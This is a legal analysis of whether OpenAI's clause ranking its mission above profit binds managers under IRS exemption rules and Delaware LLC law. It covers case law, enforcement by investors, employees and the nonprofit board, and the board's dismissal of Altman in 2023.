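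A charity that is a general partner in name but has little power may be denied tax exemption. Developers of low-income housing can obtain federal tax credits, and some local property-tax relief depends on a nonprofit's involvement. Housing Pioneers, a nonprofit, joined existing housing partnerships as a co-general partner with a 1 percent interest to split such tax benefits with the investors. It had no management responsibilities, and the only charitable work it could point to was a vague plan to survey tenants' needs. The Tax Court denied it exemption in 1993, and the appeals court affirmed.

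The IRS gave a more favourable answer in a 1997 letter ruling on low-income housing. Sanders says this was because the people responsible for the charitable side of the project had strengthened their control over the partnership's operations. A letter ruling binds the IRS only for the taxpayer who requested it, but this one is consistent with the hospital cases. A nonprofit general partner needs real authority over the housing, not just a charitable purpose on paper.

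### How OpenAI's agreements compare

OpenAI's wording is close to the IRS's. In the training text for 1999, Salins and colleagues told examiners to check whether directors had a duty to the community's health that "takes precedence over any other fiduciary duty, such as maximizing profits". Kindell, one of the three writers, was also the principal author of the 1998 ruling. OpenAI's notices also use "take precedence over" to rank the mission above profit.

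Other parts of OpenAI's structure match advice that tax lawyers were giving years earlier. Sanders recommended denying investors control and limiting their rate of return, perhaps with a reasonable cap, though he probably meant a cap lower than OpenAI's, which was 100 times the investment. He also noted that a charity could take part through a disregarded entity, as OpenAI's nonprofit did.

These similarities make it plausible that OpenAI's lawyers drew on the ruling, but no known source shows that they did. A lawyer who only wanted to protect the general partner from investors' claims might have chosen much the same words.

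They had good reason to think about the strict test, because the nonprofit did most of its work through its companies. According to its tax return, it had one employee and made $7.6 million in grants in 2024. Fortune (2024) put OpenAI's valuation at $157 billion that October. Unless the companies elected to be taxed as corporations, their activities would count as the nonprofit's own. Unlike the university, the nonprofit could not easily have called the companies' work an insubstantial part of its activities.

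OpenAI's nonprofit had more control than either real hospital charity. Its subsidiary was the manager, and the investors had no board seats to create a deadlock, so the arrangement resembled Plumstead's. But OpenAI's published clause was weaker. In Situation 1, the hospital directors themselves had a duty to put the community first, whereas the later OpenAI notices place the duty on "the Company". St. David's could also check whether an emergency room was turning people away, but there is no similar test of whether a company is ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

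OpenAI has described the obligation more firmly to the IRS than it did to investors in the notices at the front of the LLC agreements. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, the nonprofit reported that each of its related organisations was "legally bound to pursue" its mission.

### Loss of exemption as a sanction

The IRS can punish a charity whose business partner puts profit first, but doing so does not punish the partner. The United States Tax Court pointed out in *Redlands* that only the charity's status was at issue, because a partnership has no exemption to lose. St. David's had to pay income tax for 1996 and then sue for a refund, while HCA kept its stake and HCA's subsidiary kept the management contract.

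The IRS also cannot order a manager to obey a mission-priority clause. It can only decide that the charity no longer qualifies for tax exemption, which may leave less money for the purpose the clause was meant to protect. If a charity that has lost control of its hospital complains publicly that the manager is ignoring the mission, it supplies evidence against its own exemption.

Section 4958 of the federal tax code penalizes individuals through excise taxes on insiders who receive excessive benefits from a charity and on managers who knowingly approve the deal. Because these taxes deal with overpayment, a manager who neglects the mission while everyone receives a fair price would not owe them.

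The threat of losing the exemption probably has the most effect before anyone signs. Sanders expected the IRS's position to give charities significant leverage in negotiations with investors, because a charity can truthfully say that it cannot accept a deal without certain terms. Enforcement after signing is slow. St. David's formed its partnership in 1996, the IRS audited it in 1998 and, according to another Mondaq article, revoked its exemption in 2000. The jury reached its verdict in 2004. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned that regulators' depleted budgets would make it hard for them to intervene effectively.

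Losing its tax exemption would have cost OpenAI's nonprofit little at first. According to its return for 2024, it received $4,433 in contributions and about $687,000 in investment income, so it had few deductible donations to lose and little income to tax. The cost would have risen if its stake in the business began to pay out. Critics had argued that the nonprofit was already violating its exempt status, which OpenAI denied in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. The nonprofit was still filing as an exempt charity that November.

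A contract can shift some of the risk to the manager. Under the management agreement at St. David's, any action with a "material probability of adversely affecting" the charity's exemption counted as a default. The charity's representatives could then end the contract on their own, and the manager would lose decades of fees. The Fifth Circuit accepted that this gave St. David's some authority, but doubted that the charity would use that authority without HCA's consent or could ensure that the next manager was any better.

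## Whether the clause binds managers or only protects them

When the IRS approved a hypothetical hospital company in 1998, it assumed that state law would enforce the company's promise to put the community's health above profit. That assumption is fairly safe in Delaware, which lets the owners of a partnership or an LLC rewrite their managers' duties almost as they please. The effect of a particular clause is harder to determine. OpenAI's LLC notices rank "the Company's duty" to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. A court could treat those words as an order to the managers, a permission, or a warning to investors.

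The three readings lead to different results when the mission and profit conflict:

| Reading | Managers give up profit for the mission | Managers give up the mission for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | They did what the agreement requires | They broke the agreement |
| Shield | They used a freedom the agreement gives them | They used the same freedom |
| Disclosure | Default duties apply, and investors may have a claim | Default duties apply, and the managers are probably safe |

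### How far an agreement can change managers' duties

Two nearly identical sections of Delaware's commercial code govern the question: section 17-1101 for limited partnerships and section 18-1101 for LLCs. Both allow an agreement to provide that a manager's duties are "expanded or restricted or eliminated". The partnership section, titled *Construction and application of chapter and partnership agreement* in the Delaware Code, declares a policy of giving maximum effect to freedom of contract. The LLC section, which the legal site FindLaw reproduces, does the same.

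Drafters almost always use this freedom to reduce managers' duties. Vice Chancellor Laster observed in *Calumet Capital Partners LLC v. Victory Park Capital Advisors, LLC* (2026) that they could also expand duties but hardly ever do. A clause that obliges managers to serve a charitable mission would be one of these rare expansions, so a judge may hesitate to read loose wording as creating that obligation.

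An agreement can also leave a duty in place but limit the damages a manager owes for breaking it, which lawyers call exculpation. Laster stresses that this differs from removing the duty, which would mean the manager had done nothing wrong. If the agreement removes only the liability for damages, the manager has still broken the duty, and a court can order the manager to stop or undo the transaction. Such an order could be more useful than damages to a charity that wants to prevent a dangerous product launch.

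Under Delaware law, every contract includes an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise that the parties cannot remove. They also cannot excuse a manager from liability for breaking it in bad faith. They can negotiate everything else, provided the drafting is clear.

An LLC agreement eliminates fiduciary duties only if the intent to do so is "plain and unambiguous," according to the law firm Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*. In *JER Hudson GP XXI LLC v. DLE Investors, LP*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2022) quoted the reason from an earlier case, which is that drafters should have no incentive to surprise investors by removing ordinary protections in ambiguous language.

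### "Sole discretion" and good faith

The "sole and absolute discretion" in the Aestas agreement does not by itself free a manager from the duty of loyalty. In *Miller v. American Real Estate Partners* (2001), the agreement gave a general partner controlled by the financier Carl Icahn sole and complete discretion to run the partnership. The Court of Chancery let a disloyalty claim proceed because the grant of discretion did not make it plain to investors that they had given up fiduciary protections. Similarly, a trustee can have wide discretion and still have to use it for the beneficiary.

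Other agreements replace fiduciary duties with a contractual test, often that the manager must act in good faith. Courts then apply the test as written, even if it favours the manager. In *Norton v. K-Sea Transportation Partners* (2013), a general partner approved a merger from which it would collect a separate payment. The agreement conclusively presumed that the general partner acted in good faith when it relied on an expert's opinion, and the general partner had a banker's opinion that the price was fair to investors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this defeated the investors' claim.

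The long dispute over Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, a gas pipeline business, shows how such terms work together. Loews Corporation set up the partnership in 2005 and sold interests in it to the public. The agreement let the general partner, which Loews controlled, buy out the public investors if certain conditions were met. One condition was a lawyer's opinion that the partnership's tax status would, or was reasonably likely to, have a material adverse effect on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

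In March 2018 federal regulators proposed changing how they treated pipeline partnerships' taxes. The law firm Baker Botts supplied the opinion, and a second firm, Skadden, advised that the general partner's owner could reasonably accept it. The general partner then bought out the investors for about $1.5 billion. Hours after the deal closed, the regulators issued final decisions that did not affect the pipelines' maximum rates.

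The trial judge found that Baker Botts had contrived its opinion to reach the result its client wanted, and awarded the investors about $690 million. The Delaware Supreme Court overturned the award on the first appeal, in *Boardwalk Pipeline v. Bandera Master Fund LP* (2022). Under the agreement, the general partner owed no damages unless it had acted in bad faith or worse, and its reliance on an adviser conclusively established good faith. The court held that reliance on Skadden met that test.

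When the case returned to the same court three years later, Justice Traynor (2025) wrote for three of the five justices in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* and held that the general partner had broken the agreement after all. The agreement required an honest opinion, and Skadden's advice that the opinion was acceptable did not make it honest. The general partner still owed nothing because of the exculpation term, which the investors could not avoid by describing the money as an equitable remedy.

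Traynor left open whether the term also protected Loews, and sent back a claim that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court also sent back a claim that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews, in a January 2026 order in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*.

The decision helps anyone who wants a mission clause to bind managers, but only if the clause is specific. The majority called the opinion requirement a "meaningful limitation" and enforced it against a general partner whom the agreement otherwise protected heavily. A court could enforce a precise safety requirement in the same way, but it would have a harder time enforcing a general statement that the mission comes first, because nobody could identify the step the manager had skipped.

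### The narrow reach of the implied covenant

The implied covenant lets a court add a term only where the contract leaves a gap, and only if the parties would have agreed to that term had they considered the issue. In the Boardwalk case, the investors also complained that Loews had driven down the buyout price by announcing months in advance that it might buy them out. The agreement set the price by a formula and did not mention announcements, but Traynor found no gap because securities law required some disclosure and the parties could not have meant to forbid it.

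*Khan v. Warburg Pincus*, decided in April 2025, is a harsher example. After CityMD, a chain of urgent-care clinics, was sold, doctors who had held a minority stake sued the private equity firm that had controlled it. Their LLC agreement had eliminated fiduciary duties, and the judge refused to use the covenant to "inject common law fiduciary duties into a contractual relationship that eliminated them", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Dismisses Claims Relating to Sale of Company* (2025). The doctors also wanted an implied limit on the controlling owners' power to amend the agreement for their own benefit, but the amendment clause ruled this out, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Demonstrates Limitations on the Scope* (2025) explains.

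The covenant does stop some abuses of a contractual power. In *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP* (2017), a general partner asked a conflicts committee and outside investors to approve a merger with an affiliated company. Either approval would have protected the deal from challenge. An investor alleged that the general partner had misled investors about the committee's independence. The agreement had removed fiduciary duties, including any duty to disclose, but the Delaware Supreme Court inferred a promise not to obtain that protection by deception.

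In *Calumet*, the firm Victory Park paid $5 million for a tenth of a business that lent money to law firms. Victory Park's funds had the first chance to finance each new loan and could refuse in their sole discretion. The lender alleged that the funds dragged out negotiations, rejected loans at the last minute to deprive it of income, and secretly made one of the rejected loans. Laster allowed the implied-covenant claim to go forward, but he was ruling on the complaint alone, so no court had yet found that any of this happened.

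These cases suggest that the covenant would do little for an investor who wanted more profit from OpenAI, because the notices directly address the choice between mission and profit and the chance that investors will receive nothing. The covenant might do more if managers reached a decision dishonestly. For example, if they hid a safety report from the nonprofit's board to win its approval for a launch, the board's complaint would resemble the one in *Dieckman*.

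### Why a corporation has less room

The owners of an ordinary corporation cannot waive its directors' loyalty so freely. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, the classified-advertising site, whose two controlling stockholders charged for few of its services. eBay, a commercial rival, owned about 28 percent of the company. The controllers adopted a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if eBay tried to buy more shares, and they argued that the plan protected craigslist's culture of community service. Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down, holding that directors who choose the for-profit corporate form must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

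The craigslist directors lost partly because they openly sought to keep the company from being run for its stockholders' wealth. Delaware judges defer to honest business decisions, so a director who gives away a service and describes it as marketing usually wins.

Corporate law is somewhat more flexible than the case suggests. Laster (2023) explained in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al* that a corporation's founders can orient its directors' duties by giving it a particular purpose. Directors must then pursue that purpose and may not substitute one they prefer. Stockholders can also promise not to sue over a specific transaction, but Laster wrote that a broad waiver of all fiduciary claims would be a "non-starter". Delaware also offers the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against other interests.

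The LLC form therefore mattered to OpenAI, because it let investors agree in advance to put a mission above profit. The craigslist directors had openly stated that preference and lost in court because of it.

### The clause as a duty

In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete argued that the sentence ranking the mission above profit created "a legally binding obligation for the company's management". The wording gives that view some support, because the drafters wrote "duty" when they could have written that the company "may" favour the mission if they wanted only to permit it. OpenAI's statements to the public and to the IRS also support this reading.

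The best precedent is a 1996 case about mobile phones. As Zurn recounts it, Cincinnati Bell was a limited partner in a local cellular business and wanted the general partner, Ameritech, to sell it. Cincinnati Bell argued that the partnership's purpose was to generate economic returns, but the purpose stated in the agreement was to fund, establish and provide cellular service in the area. The judge, again William Chandler, held that Ameritech was "under a duty to carry out the Partnership's purpose" unless that became impracticable or all the partners agreed to dissolve.

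If providing phone service can be a purpose that a general partner must carry out, so can advancing OpenAI's mission. The analogy is imperfect, because it is easier to see whether a company provides phone service than whether it advances a mission. Chandler also made the remark while protecting a general partner that wanted to follow the purpose, so he did not have to punish one that had abandoned it.

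The duty of loyalty also leads to this result. Laster explains that a manager who intentionally serves a purpose other than the company's best interests acts in bad faith, whatever the motive. If the company exists for a mission, managers who knowingly sacrificed that mission for profit would be disloyal, much as managers of an ordinary for-profit company would be if they sacrificed profit for a private cause.

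This route is open only if the managers still owe a duty of loyalty, which depends on the unpublished Section 6.4. A drafter who wants to protect managers from investors has good reason to remove fiduciary duties altogether, but that would also remove the duty most likely to bind managers to the mission. A more careful drafter would remove the duty of loyalty to investors' returns and expressly keep a duty of loyalty to the mission.

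Even a broad waiver might not eliminate a manager's duty to the mission. The agreement in *Calumet* provided that managers would have "only the duties provided in this Agreement". If Section 6.4 used that common formula, a claimant could argue that the duty to the mission was one of those duties. A manager would answer that the agreement places that duty on the company. Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement* describes a decision that gives the claimant some support, suggesting that other wording in an agreement can restore duties its drafters had clearly eliminated. A claimant would have a stronger case under the 2019 partnership notice, which named the general partner as the one with the duty.

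### The clause as a shield

Most of the mission paragraph is easier to understand as protection for managers. People disclaim any obligation to make a profit or pay out cash to defeat lawsuits by investors. Reading the paragraph as protection also fits the habit Laster noticed, since the drafters would then be cutting back what managers owe.

*JER Hudson* shows how much protection a company's purpose can give. A fund created in 2002 invested in partnerships that owned low-income housing, and its investors received federal tax credits in return. Once the credits ran out, the local partnership that owned one apartment complex was to transfer it to a nonprofit at a below-market price. The tax programme allowed such transfers in order to keep housing affordable.

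By 2020 one of the fund's investors, DLE, had new owners, who valued the property at about $9.65 million and demanded either a sale or a buyout at what they considered fair market value. The fund's general partner refused, took legal advice and let the nonprofit have the property. DLE then tried to remove the general partner, arguing that it should have fought the transfer.

Zurn ruled for the general partner after a trial. She reasoned that a general partner is the investors' agent only for the purpose they all agreed on, so it cannot owe them a duty to act against that purpose. The fund's purpose was to exchange investors' money for tax credits, and blocking a transfer to a nonprofit was no part of that. The general partner had a second defence because the agreement replaced the default duties with a narrower duty to safeguard the fund's assets.

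Her reasoning answers an objection to the shield reading, which is that the LLC notices never mention fiduciary duties and so cannot clearly remove them. The managers can accept a duty to pursue the company's purpose and point out that the purpose is the mission, so they don't need to show that the duties are gone.

OpenAI's position was weaker than the housing fund's in one respect. The fund's original investors had already received the tax credits they paid for and had forecast that the property would be worth nothing to them after 2020, so DLE was asking for a windfall. An OpenAI investor that received nothing would have lost its whole return, and could point to payout caps worth billions of dollars as evidence that everyone expected a profitable business. The managers would reply that the caps limited payouts but didn't promise any.

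The weakness of the shield reading is that it makes "duty" mean "option". Managers could favour the mission one day and profit the next, and the sentence that ranks the mission above profit would never require them to follow that ranking. Courts try to give every term some effect, but the sentence would still have an effect as a shield, because it would defeat an investor's claim that profit came first.

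### The clause as a disclosure

An investor could argue that the purple box did not change anyone's duties, because it sits where issuers put risk warnings and leaves the details to Section 6.4. If Delaware requires plain language to remove fiduciary duties, the box may be too vague to do so, since it never mentions them. The investor could accept that OpenAI might fail or spend years on research and still insist that the managers try to make money.

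This argument works for the donation warning but less well for the mission paragraph, because a sentence that lets the company spend its cash "without any obligation to the Members" changes what members can demand. A court would also read the notice together with the rest of the agreement, as Zurn did to find what the partners in the housing fund intended.

Even if the donation warning is only a disclosure, it could still help the managers in a dispute with an investor. Besides the wording of the purpose clause, Zurn looked at the fund's course of conduct and at years of financial forecasts, because they showed what the partners reasonably expected when they made their bargain. By the same reasoning, the warning would help prove that investors knew the company did not exist mainly to enrich them.

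### A delayed release and an early one

Suppose a company with the same notice as OpenAI's LLC finishes a model that it expects to earn $1 billion in profit over the next year. Its safety staff find that the model can help people attack electricity grids, and they ask for 12 months to fix the problem. One investor is entitled to a tenth of any profits the company pays out, so its share of the year's profit would be $100 million.

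In the first case, the managers grant the delay, a rival takes the customers, and the $1 billion is permanently lost. The investor sues. Even before the mission is considered, the investor would have trouble claiming a share of the lost money, because the managers could have spent all of it on research and paid out nothing. It would have to claim instead that the delay reduced the value of its stake.

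The managers might win even without a mission-priority clause. Delaware courts presume that a manager acted on good information and in the honest belief that the decision was best for the company. An attack on the grid could bring lawsuits and drive customers away, so a careful manager who thought only about long-term value might also have waited.

The clause becomes important if the managers were candid. Suppose they wrote in their minutes that they expect never to recover the money and are waiting because a release would endanger the public. Those minutes would be the investor's best evidence in a case against an ordinary corporation, but under the clause they support the managers' defence, because the investor agreed that the mission outranks profit and the minutes record that the managers were following it.

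If the investor replied that the notice frees only "the Company" and not its managers, *JER Hudson* would be a good answer. The implied covenant would not help the investor either, because the agreement covers the subject.

The managers would lose this protection if safety were a pretext, for example if they secretly owned shares in the rival or wanted to frighten the investor into selling its stake cheaply. They should also be careful about what they tell investors. In *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P*, the manager of a fund that bought shares in the rocket company SpaceX had used a contractual power to expel a Chinese investor that had put in $50 million. Vice Chancellor Laster (2025) ruled for the defendants on every claim but one. The investor could recover nominal damages because the manager had not been candid when the two sides spoke.

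In the second case, the managers overrule the safety staff and release the model at once, and the company earns the $1 billion. Even if someone has the legal right to sue for the sake of the mission, which is itself a difficult question, that person has a much harder argument to make than the managers had in the first case.

The claimant must first show that the managers owed a duty to the mission. If Section 6.4 removed their fiduciary duties and placed the duty to the mission on the company alone, the claimant may have a case only against the company.

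The claimant must also show that the release was contrary to the mission. The notice doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The managers could say that a year's delay would have let a less careful rival take the lead, and the Charter's principle of technical leadership would support them. They could also say that millions of people benefited from the model. The claimant has the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the evidence on each side is equally convincing.

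The managers could also testify that they will spend $300 million of the profit on safety research and most of the rest on computing power for the next model. They could then say that they never ranked profit above the mission, because they earned the profit to pay for the mission. This argument is hard to refute, since a company that spends billions of dollars on research does need revenue. But if accepted without limit, it would justify any profitable release, and the ranking would not constrain the managers at all.

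A good-faith standard would protect the managers even more. If Section 6.4 contained a term like Boardwalk's, and the managers hired an outside consultant who advised that the release was acceptable, their reliance on that advice could conclusively establish their good faith. They would then owe no damages, even if a judge later found that they had broken the agreement.

The claimant's best chance would be an internal record in which the managers wrote that the release would probably set back the mission and that they were going ahead to raise the share price before a sale. Managers who have read the clause are unlikely to write this down. If they did, they could hardly claim to have believed that they were serving the mission. If they still owed the mission any duty, the record would be strong evidence of bad faith, which exculpation terms like Boardwalk's do not cover.

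The timing of the claim would also matter. A claimant who learned of the plan before the launch could ask for an order to stop it, and a term that bars only damages would not prevent that. After the launch, the claimant would have to put a dollar value on the harm to the mission, even though the company was $1 billion richer.

The second case would be much easier if the clause were more specific. For example, the agreement could bar any release until the head of safety had certified, in good faith, that the model met a written standard. The claimant would then only need to show that the managers had no certificate, or that the head of safety did not believe the one they had, rather than prove what benefits humanity. The investors in Boardwalk proved something very similar about a lawyer's opinion after seven years of litigation, but the general partner still did not have to pay them damages.

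## What investors, employees and the nonprofit parent can enforce

Investors and employees with stakes would have had to bring a legal claim to enforce OpenAI's mission-priority clause, but the nonprofit parent could replace the people in charge without proving they had done anything wrong.

### Direct and derivative suits

The owner of a stake in a Delaware LLC or partnership can sue in two ways. In a direct suit, the owner sues over a harm to itself, such as a payout the company owed it but did not make, and keeps what it recovers. In a derivative suit, the owner brings a claim that belongs to the company, usually against the people who run it, and any damages go to the company.

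If managers sacrifice the mission for profit, the owners may well be richer, so none of them has an obvious loss to sue over directly. An owner could still argue that the clause is a promise to every member and ask a judge to make the managers keep it. If the judge saw the breach as a wrong to the company, the owner would have to sue derivatively, on the company's behalf.

Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, only a member or an assignee (someone who holds a member's financial interest without being a member) can bring a derivative suit for an LLC. The plaintiff must have had that status at the time of the disputed transaction, or have taken over the interest, in a way the statute allows, from someone who did. The managers must have refused to bring the case or be unlikely to agree to it, and the complaint must explain this in detail. A plaintiff who wins may recover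 reasonable legal costs. The Delaware Code's *§ 17-1002. Proper plaintiff* applies the same rule on who may sue to limited partnerships, with partners in place of members.

Courts apply the membership rule strictly, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in *CML V, LLC, et al. v. Bax, et al* (2011). CML lent about $34 million to JetDirect, a private-jet company that had grown by buying smaller rivals and whose auditor had warned of weak financial controls. JetDirect defaulted in June 2007 and was insolvent by January 2008. With interest, the debt passed $40 million. CML alleged that the managers had approved four acquisitions without knowing the company's true finances, and that some of them later arranged to sell JetDirect's assets to businesses they controlled.

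The court dismissed the case without deciding whether CML's allegations were true, because CML was a lender and the LLC statute provides that the plaintiff in a derivative suit "must" be a member or an assignee. CML had argued that once a company is insolvent, only its creditors have a reason to sue. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware corporation can sue derivatively, but the judges held that the legislature was free to choose a different rule for LLCs. They added that CML could have protected itself in the loan contract, for example by bargaining for an assignee's interest, or for control of the board, if JetDirect became insolvent.

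The people OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit are in a weaker position than CML, since most of them have no contract with OpenAI through which to negotiate rights. A safety organisation or a member of the public owns no stake in OpenAI Global, so neither could sue on the company's behalf, even if every owner preferred to ignore the mission. A company can give outsiders such rights by contract, but the published parts of OpenAI's agreements do not.

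The same rule would have made it harder for most of OpenAI's backers to sue on behalf of OpenAI Global. Employees, and investors other than Microsoft, held their stakes through companies above it in the ownership chain, so they would have had to persuade a court to let them sue through each company in between.

### Why investors would rarely sue for the mission

An investor seeking to enforce the clause would do best to ask for an order stopping the breach, because any damages would go to the company, which had profited from the breach.

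An investor who won a lawsuit to enforce the mission clause would usually lose money. If blocking a launch reduced the company's value by $500 million, an investor who owned a tenth of the company would lose about $50 million, plus legal fees. Investors gain the most from not suing in the cases that fit the clause best, where managers choose a large profit over the mission.

A charitable foundation with a stake, such as Reid Hoffman's, might care more about the mission than the return. An ordinary investor might also use the mission to protect its own interests. If the managers wanted to sell the company to the investor's main competitor, for example, the investor could object that the buyer was careless about safety, and it might be right, whatever its motive. But it would drop the case as soon as the managers offered it a good enough price.

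Investors are much more likely to sue managers who gave up profit, and the managers would then cite the clause in their defence.

### Employees with units and the release of claims

Employees have better reasons than investors to want the clause enforced. Some join for the mission, and they can see what the managers do. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI until the end of 2024, left after learning that it was dissolving its AGI Readiness team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, to which she was not a party, that the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

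Employees also held units whose value depended on profit. Under the Aestas, LLC agreement, a departing member had 60 days to sign a general release giving up legal claims. A member who did not sign had all their units cancelled, including vested ones, and had to return any payouts received since leaving.

OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day deadline in a letter to a departing employee. The release form that went with it was broader than the term in the agreement:

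| | Aestas agreement, April 2023 | OpenAI's release form, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Aestas and its other members | OpenAI's operating company and its directors, officers, equity holders and affiliates |
| Claims given up | All matters relating to Aestas, up to the member's departure | Any claim over conduct up to the date of the form, including breach of contract, fraud and whistleblowing |
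| Main exceptions | Later conduct; certain unpaid payouts; rights to have legal costs covered | Claims that the law does not let people give up; taking part in government investigations |

The agreement did not name the manager, OpenAI GP LLC, among those protected, but the form probably covered it as an affiliate. Anyone enforcing the mission would most want to sue the manager. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter on the manager's behalf, declaring the employee a "Withdrawn Member", which started the 60 days. The manager was thus asking a potential plaintiff to give up claims against it.

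Suppose an engineer is convinced that the managers have broken the mission-priority clause. She leaves with vested units worth $2 million, which she will lose unless she signs a release giving up her right to sue. If she refuses to sign, sues derivatively and wins, the damages go to the company, and she may recover her legal costs. She might therefore sign even if she cared a great deal about the mission.

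She might argue later that a derivative claim belonged to the company and was not hers to release. But the form also required private arbitration in San Francisco for disputes about the released matters, and the arbitrator had to award the winner's legal fees wherever the law allowed it. Either side could still ask a court for an urgent order. The form left her free to give information to state and federal agencies, which may be a more promising route for a former employee who can't afford a lawsuit.

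The release did not cover what the managers did after she signed, but by then she would have had little means to challenge it. Under the agreement, former members became assignees. Delaware's statute lets assignees sue derivatively, but these assignees had no vote and no right to see the company's records. Once a year, they could pay an accounting firm to check whether they had received the payouts they were owed, but the firm could tell them nothing else. That would give them little information for the detailed complaint the statute requires. The company could also buy out an assignee at fair market value at any time, and someone with no remaining interest can't start a derivative suit.

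The term became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had tied vested equity to signing exit papers that also barred former staff from criticising the company. According to Business Insider, the language had been standard since 2019, and some people had only seven days to sign. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. His signature is on the April 2023 Aestas agreement, which contains the provision.

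On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also freed most of them from the ban on criticism. In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Quartz, OpenAI said it would drop the ban from its standard exit papers.

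If OpenAI keeps its promise, the engineer in the example can now refuse to sign and keep her $2 million. But neither report mentions any change to the releases that former employees had already signed. Those employees could speak more freely, but may still have given up their claims over anything that happened before they left. The manager also kept its power to decide who could sell units in a tender offer.

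### The nonprofit's power to replace managers

The nonprofit parent could enforce the mission without suing because it owned all of OpenAI GP LLC. Its board could replace the people running that company and, through them, change the decisions of every company below it.

Removal is a better remedy than a lawsuit for a clause as vague as OpenAI's. A plaintiff suing over a product launch would have to persuade a judge that it conflicted with the mission, while the nonprofit's directors only have to reach that conclusion themselves, in good faith, and can act before the launch. They can also remove an executive who has broken no rule but whose judgement they no longer trust. If they later decide that a former executive's breach harmed the company, they can have the company sue.

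The nonprofit parent can remove executives because it owns the entity that manages the company, and it would have this power even without a mission-priority clause. The clause makes the power safer to use, because the charity can cite it if investors accuse it of disloyalty for removing a successful executive for the sake of the mission.

Unlike investors, the nonprofit also had a duty to pursue the mission. But a board can supervise managers only if it is separate from them, and OpenAI's board was only partly separate. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board while he was chief executive of both the operating business and OpenAI GP LLC, which the board was supposed to supervise.

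In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. The three outside directors were not a majority, so dismissing Altman required the vote of Sutskever, who worked under him.

The directors also depended on executives for much of what they knew about the company. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. She also said he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A director who doubts what the chief executive tells the board can't easily judge whether the company is putting the mission first.

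Eldar and Ørberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, argue that lawmakers should worry less about a nonprofit's independence from its founders and donors than about its independence from investors in the business. In their view, American law has few safeguards against outside investors' influence on nonprofit-controlled businesses. Their proposal would help with directors who represent investors, but not with those close to management. The overlap between OpenAI's nonprofit and its company has since grown. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported critics' concern that the two had essentially the same board after the 2025 restructuring. If a nonprofit's directors will not act against themselves or against managers who are their colleagues, only the authorities that supervise charities can make them.

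### The dismissal of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, and removed him and Brockman as directors. By Monday, some of OpenAI's venture capital investors were considering legal action to get him back. *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that it was not yet clear what they would allege. They had a lot to lose, because most of them had invested that April at a valuation of $29 billion, and a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion was under way when the board acted.

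The investors had few rights they could enforce. They could not vote out the directors, as investors in an ordinary company might have (Fortune, 2023). The investment documents that Fortune reviewed did not appear to contain anything like a "key man" clause, which gives investors certain rights if a particular executive leaves.

Law professors also doubted that investors had a strong case. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut told Reuters that "nobody exactly" was "in the seat of an injured investor". Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought that using an LLC might further protect the nonprofit's directors, and that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue. *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, also reports his point that companies can fire visionary founders, as Apple did with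 Steve Jobs.

Altman returned within days and no investor is known to have sued, so the episode is weak evidence of how well the clause works as a defence. In the reported comments, the professors relied on the nonprofit's control, the LLC form and boards' wide freedom in business decisions. They did not mention the sentence ranking the mission above profit. Dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary board decision, so the directors would probably have won a lawsuit without that sentence.

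The directors would have needed the clause if investors had accused them of disloyalty for knowingly destroying the company's value. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) saw no apparent conflict of interest in the dismissal, except that the directors might have acted mainly to entrench themselves as a bloc of "effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A mission-priority clause would not protect directors who merely wanted to keep their seats.

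The public record doesn't support the idea that the board enforced the clause by dismissing Altman for putting profit above the mission. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

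The summary comes from OpenAI, which had just reinstated Altman and did not publish the full report. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* is more favourable to the old board, suggesting that the directors were worried they were losing the ability to supervise Altman, including the ability to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. If so, the dismissal did concern the mission, but indirectly. The directors used their power to choose the chief executive, which did not require finding that he had broken any agreement.

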